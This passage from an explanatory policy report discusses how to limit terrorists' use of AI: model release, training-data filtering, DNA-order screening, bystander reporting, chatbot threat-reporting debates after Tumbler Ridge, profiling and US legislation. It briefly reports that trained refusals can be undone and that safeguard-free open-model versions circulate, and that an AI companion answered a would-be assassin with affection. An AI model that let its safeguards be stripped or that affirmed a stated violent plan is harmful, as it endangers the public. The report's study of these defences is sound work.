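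The risk from releasing a model depends on what it can do that available models cannot. Withholding a model protects nobody if anyone can already download ten others that are just as capable. But releasing the first model that could guide a beginner through making a biological weapon permanently removes a barrier. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor. If the gap in biology is similar, which is not certain, safeguards on closed models provide months of protection rather than years. That time is still useful if governments use it to work on other defences.

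Tech Against Terrorism wants independent testing and limits on distributing versions of open models that lack safeguards. It does not want to ban open models altogether. Hugging Face replied that it removes material that breaks its rules but that some of the recommendations could harm open research. Limits on distribution would make versions without safeguards harder for casual users to find, but would not affect copies people already have.

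Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model learns less that could help an attacker. In a 2025 study called *Deep Ignorance*, researchers from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute did this with a fairly small model. Restoring the missing knowledge was much harder than undoing a trained refusal, and the model's general performance did not noticeably suffer. Whether this works as well for the largest models is an open question, because a capable model might work out some of the missing knowledge for itself.

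### DNA orders and other supplies

Controlling supplies works whichever AI model the attacker has used. Many biologists order custom-made DNA from companies. A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. It can then ask questions, refuse the order or tell the authorities.

Many of the largest suppliers have voluntarily screened orders since 2009 as members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. But screening costs money, so a supplier that skips it can charge less. This price advantage is the best argument for a legal requirement, which the heads of the leading AI companies asked Congress to impose in June 2026. A 2024 federal framework covered only researchers with federal funding, who were told to buy from suppliers that screen. President Donald Trump ordered officials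 to revise the framework in May 2025.

Voluntary screening leaves gaps. In a test that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in 2024, researchers with FBI approval placed orders that should have raised questions, and 36 of 38 suppliers filled them. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists reported weaknesses in several screening programs, having first worked with the programs' makers to fix most of them. Both studies show that outsiders need to test screening regularly. Screening can still be useful, because its software can be improved and a determined inspector can find a careless supplier before an attacker does.

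DNA screening protects only against attacks that need made-to-order DNA. It would not have stopped Aum Shinrikyo's chemical attacks or the Rajneeshees' poisonings. Governments use other controls for chemicals and radioactive material. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention check industrial sites that handle certain chemicals. European Union rules that took effect in 2021 bar most private buyers from purchasing some ingredients of explosives and require sellers to report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. The US government has helped hospitals replace some machines containing radioactive material with X-ray machines, which contain none that could be stolen.

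An alert seller can keep materials from an attacker, which a chatbot filter cannot do. In 2011 a chemical supplier in North Carolina told the FBI about an order from Khalid Aldawsari, a Saudi student in Texas whose journal described his hopes for jihad. A freight company had also become suspicious. Aldawsari had looked up a good deal of information by himself, but he still needed somebody to sell him materials. He is now serving a life sentence. The Delhi cell shows the limits of such controls, since its associates gathered a very large stock of explosive material before the police seized it. Rules can also lapse, as American regulations on security at high-risk chemical plants did in July 2023, when Congress did not renew them.

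### People who notice

A relative, a neighbour or a police officer may still notice a plot that gets past an AI company and a supplier. Kevin Strom and colleagues studied 86 plots against the United States between 1999 and 2009 and found that more than 80 per cent of the foiled ones were discovered through observations by the police or the public. Many of those observations came from ordinary police work and reports of suspicious behaviour, without sophisticated surveillance.

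Lone actors often tell someone what they intend to do. In a 2014 study of 119 of them, Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert found that in about 64 per cent of cases the attacker had told family or friends that they intended to commit terrorism-related acts. This is encouraging because a lone actor has no accomplice who could inform on the plot. But telling someone helps only if that person takes it seriously and knows whom to call. In interviews in Britain and Australia, Paul Thomas, Michele Grossman and colleagues found that people worried that reporting someone they loved would ruin that person's life. They might come forward earlier if a call could lead to counselling as well as to arrest.

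AI could weaken this protection, because someone who confides in a chatbot may feel less need to confide in a friend. Only the company that runs the chatbot could then notice the warning. Jaswant Singh Chail told his AI companion that he was an assassin, and it replied that it loved him.

### When should a chatbot company call the police?

When AI companies should report threats to police became an urgent question in Canada after the Tumbler Ridge shootings of February 2026, because OpenAI had banned the attacker's account months earlier without telling the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said it "looks like" the company could have prevented the killings, and he backed a consistent national threshold for reporting threats, CKOM reported. OpenAI said it would have reported the attacker's messages to police under the policy changes it has made since the ban, according to the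 Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages* (2026). The company also promised to improve its referrals and its detection of repeat offenders, Global News reported.

Michael Geist (2026), a law professor at the University of Ottawa, objects on privacy grounds that making companies report private conversations would encourage them to watch their customers more closely. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, he compares it with asking Google to monitor emails and report on them. The comparison is not exact, because a chatbot company supplies the other half of the conversation and often scans for abuse already. But a legal duty would give the company a reason to scan and keep more conversations and to show more of them to its staff. People with violent thoughts who wanted help might stop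 mentioning them. The most careful plotters would move to an open-weight model, where nobody would monitor their conversations.

False alarms are a more practical problem. *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, notes that even health professionals find threats hard to assess, although they know a patient's history. An AI company has only fragments of text, and a duty to report would push it to report when in doubt. Emily Laidlaw, who studies cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, called reporting every suspicion "just not workable" in the Lethbridge Herald's *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026).

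Suppose, for example, that ten of a chatbot's ten million users are planning an attack, and an automatic system flags nine of them along with 0.1 per cent of everyone else. That adds about 10,000 false alarms, from people such as novelists, angry teenagers and users making bad jokes. Reporting everyone flagged to the police would waste officers' time and frighten thousands of innocent people. If trained reviewers dismissed 99 per cent of the false alarms but also missed three of the nine plotters, the police would receive 106 reports, six of them about real plotters. The police could manage that number, but they would still investigate 100 innocent people.

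The Tumbler Ridge case supports both sides of the debate over whether AI companies should have to report threats to the police. CIGI points out that the police knew about the attacker's mental health crises and about guns in the home, while OpenAI knew only what was in the chats. This shows how little a company can know about a user, but it also means that the police might have understood the messages better than OpenAI did. A narrow duty to report specific and credible threats, after a person has reviewed them, seems easier to defend than either silence or a duty to report everything.

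Under section 51 of Canada's proposed Safe Social Media Act, Bill C-34, a chatbot would have to break off the conversation when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people, according to the text published by the Parliament of Canada. Social media companies would have to disclose any criteria they use for notifying police, and how often they do so. *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an opinion article in The Epoch Times, objects that companies could comply with section 51 only by monitoring every conversation. That is true in a sense, but a chatbot has to process every message to answer it, and privacy suffers much more if the company also stores what it finds or passes it on.

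*The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026) reports that by 5 December 2026 the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left on the bill and planned to consider amendments in the new year. British Columbia has separately asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, according to *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (iNFOnews.ca, 2026).

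### Communities under suspicion

Any system that looks for religiously motivated attackers may end up watching people only because they are religious. After September 11, the New York police department's Demographics Unit mapped Muslim neighbourhoods and sent plain-clothes officers to listen in cafés and shops. In 2012 a senior officer testified that no lead from the unit had started a terrorism investigation in the previous six years. The department closed the unit in 2014.

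The failure is unsurprising, because if four people in a community of four million would ever carry out an attack, a programme that watches the whole community watches about a million innocent people for each attacker. The programme may also discourage the people best placed to help. The sociologist Charles Kurzman found in 2011 that, among 120 Muslim American terrorism suspects for whom the source of the first information was known, that information came from other Muslim Americans in 48 cases. A survey of 300 Muslims in the New York area by Tom Tyler, Stephen Schulhofer and Aziz Huq found that those who thought the police acted fairly were more willing to work with them. The survey cannot prove that unfair policing caused people to withhold information, but treating them as suspects could plausibly have that effect.

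Searching for a particular belief also misses dangerous people who do not hold it. Before a teenager murdered three girls in Southport, England, in July 2024, teachers referred him three times to Prevent, the British programme that tries to stop people becoming terrorists. Officials closed his case each time. A review later found that they had given too much weight to his lack of a clear ideology and too little to his interest in violence.

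AI companies could repeat both mistakes at a much larger scale. Millions of people ask chatbots about martyrdom, jihad or the end of the world because they are studying scripture, writing a sermon or worried about a cousin. A filter that treated those words as warning signs would hide the few real threats among false alarms and insult everyone else. A stated plan, a chosen target or an attempt to obtain a weapon is better evidence of a threat, whatever the person's religion.

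### Limiting the harm

Some attacks will get past every barrier, so the last group of measures reduces deaths when that happens. Vaccines can protect people before or soon after exposure, monitoring can reveal an outbreak early, and hospitals can treat the injured. None of this requires identifying the attacker or knowing whether AI was involved. The same measures also help with natural epidemics and industrial accidents, so the money is not wasted if no attack comes.

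Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain approved a vaccine in early December. That was very fast for a vaccine, but about 1.5 million people had died by then. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund for vaccines, wants to cut the time to 100 days. Even at that speed, other measures would have to slow an outbreak while factories made the doses.

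Detection has a mixed record. The US government's BioWatch programme has placed air samplers in more than 30 cities since 2003. They have produced dozens of alarms, none caused by an attack, and in 2015 federal auditors found that officials lacked reliable information about what the system could detect. Testing sewage for viruses, which became common during the pandemic, is also useful for ordinary public health, but it detects a disease only after people have caught it.

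Chemical attacks leave almost no time for any of this, so the outcome depends heavily on hospitals. On the morning of the Tokyo subway attack, Nobuo Yanagisawa, a doctor in Matsumoto, recognised the symptoms from television reports because he had seen victims of Aum's earlier attack. He telephoned hospitals in Tokyo to tell their doctors what they were probably treating. Countries can prepare hospitals for chemical attacks by training staff and stocking antidotes.

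A good response may also discourage some attackers. In the simple model of an attacker's choice, a mass-casualty plan with a 13 per cent chance of success was worth 13 to someone who did not fear punishment, slightly more than the 12 for a conventional attack. If vaccines and quick treatment halved what a success was worth, the plan would be worth 6.5. But the attacker has to know about these defences and believe in them, and an apocalyptic group that expects God to finish the work might do neither.

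### Laws in the United States

Congress has considered a modest bill that would require the Department of Homeland Security to assess the threat from terrorists' use of AI every year. The House of Representatives passed it by voice vote on 19 November 2025, and it went to a Senate committee the next day, according to LegiScan's *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025). LegiScan showed no further action by early September 2026. In June, Sen. Rick Scott (2026) introduced a Senate version that would make the assessments public, and it went to the same committee.

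The bill would help by providing better information, but it would not restrict any AI model or require anyone to report a user. Such information is scarce. In March the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) asked Congress's auditor to find out what is known about how AI has changed terrorists' abilities, and how federal agencies work with technology companies to limit its misuse.

California went further with a 2025 law that requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with CBRN weapons, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. An event counts as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Disclosure lets outsiders compare a company's promises with its conduct, but the law mostly leaves each developer to decide which safeguards are good enough.

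The federal bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends.
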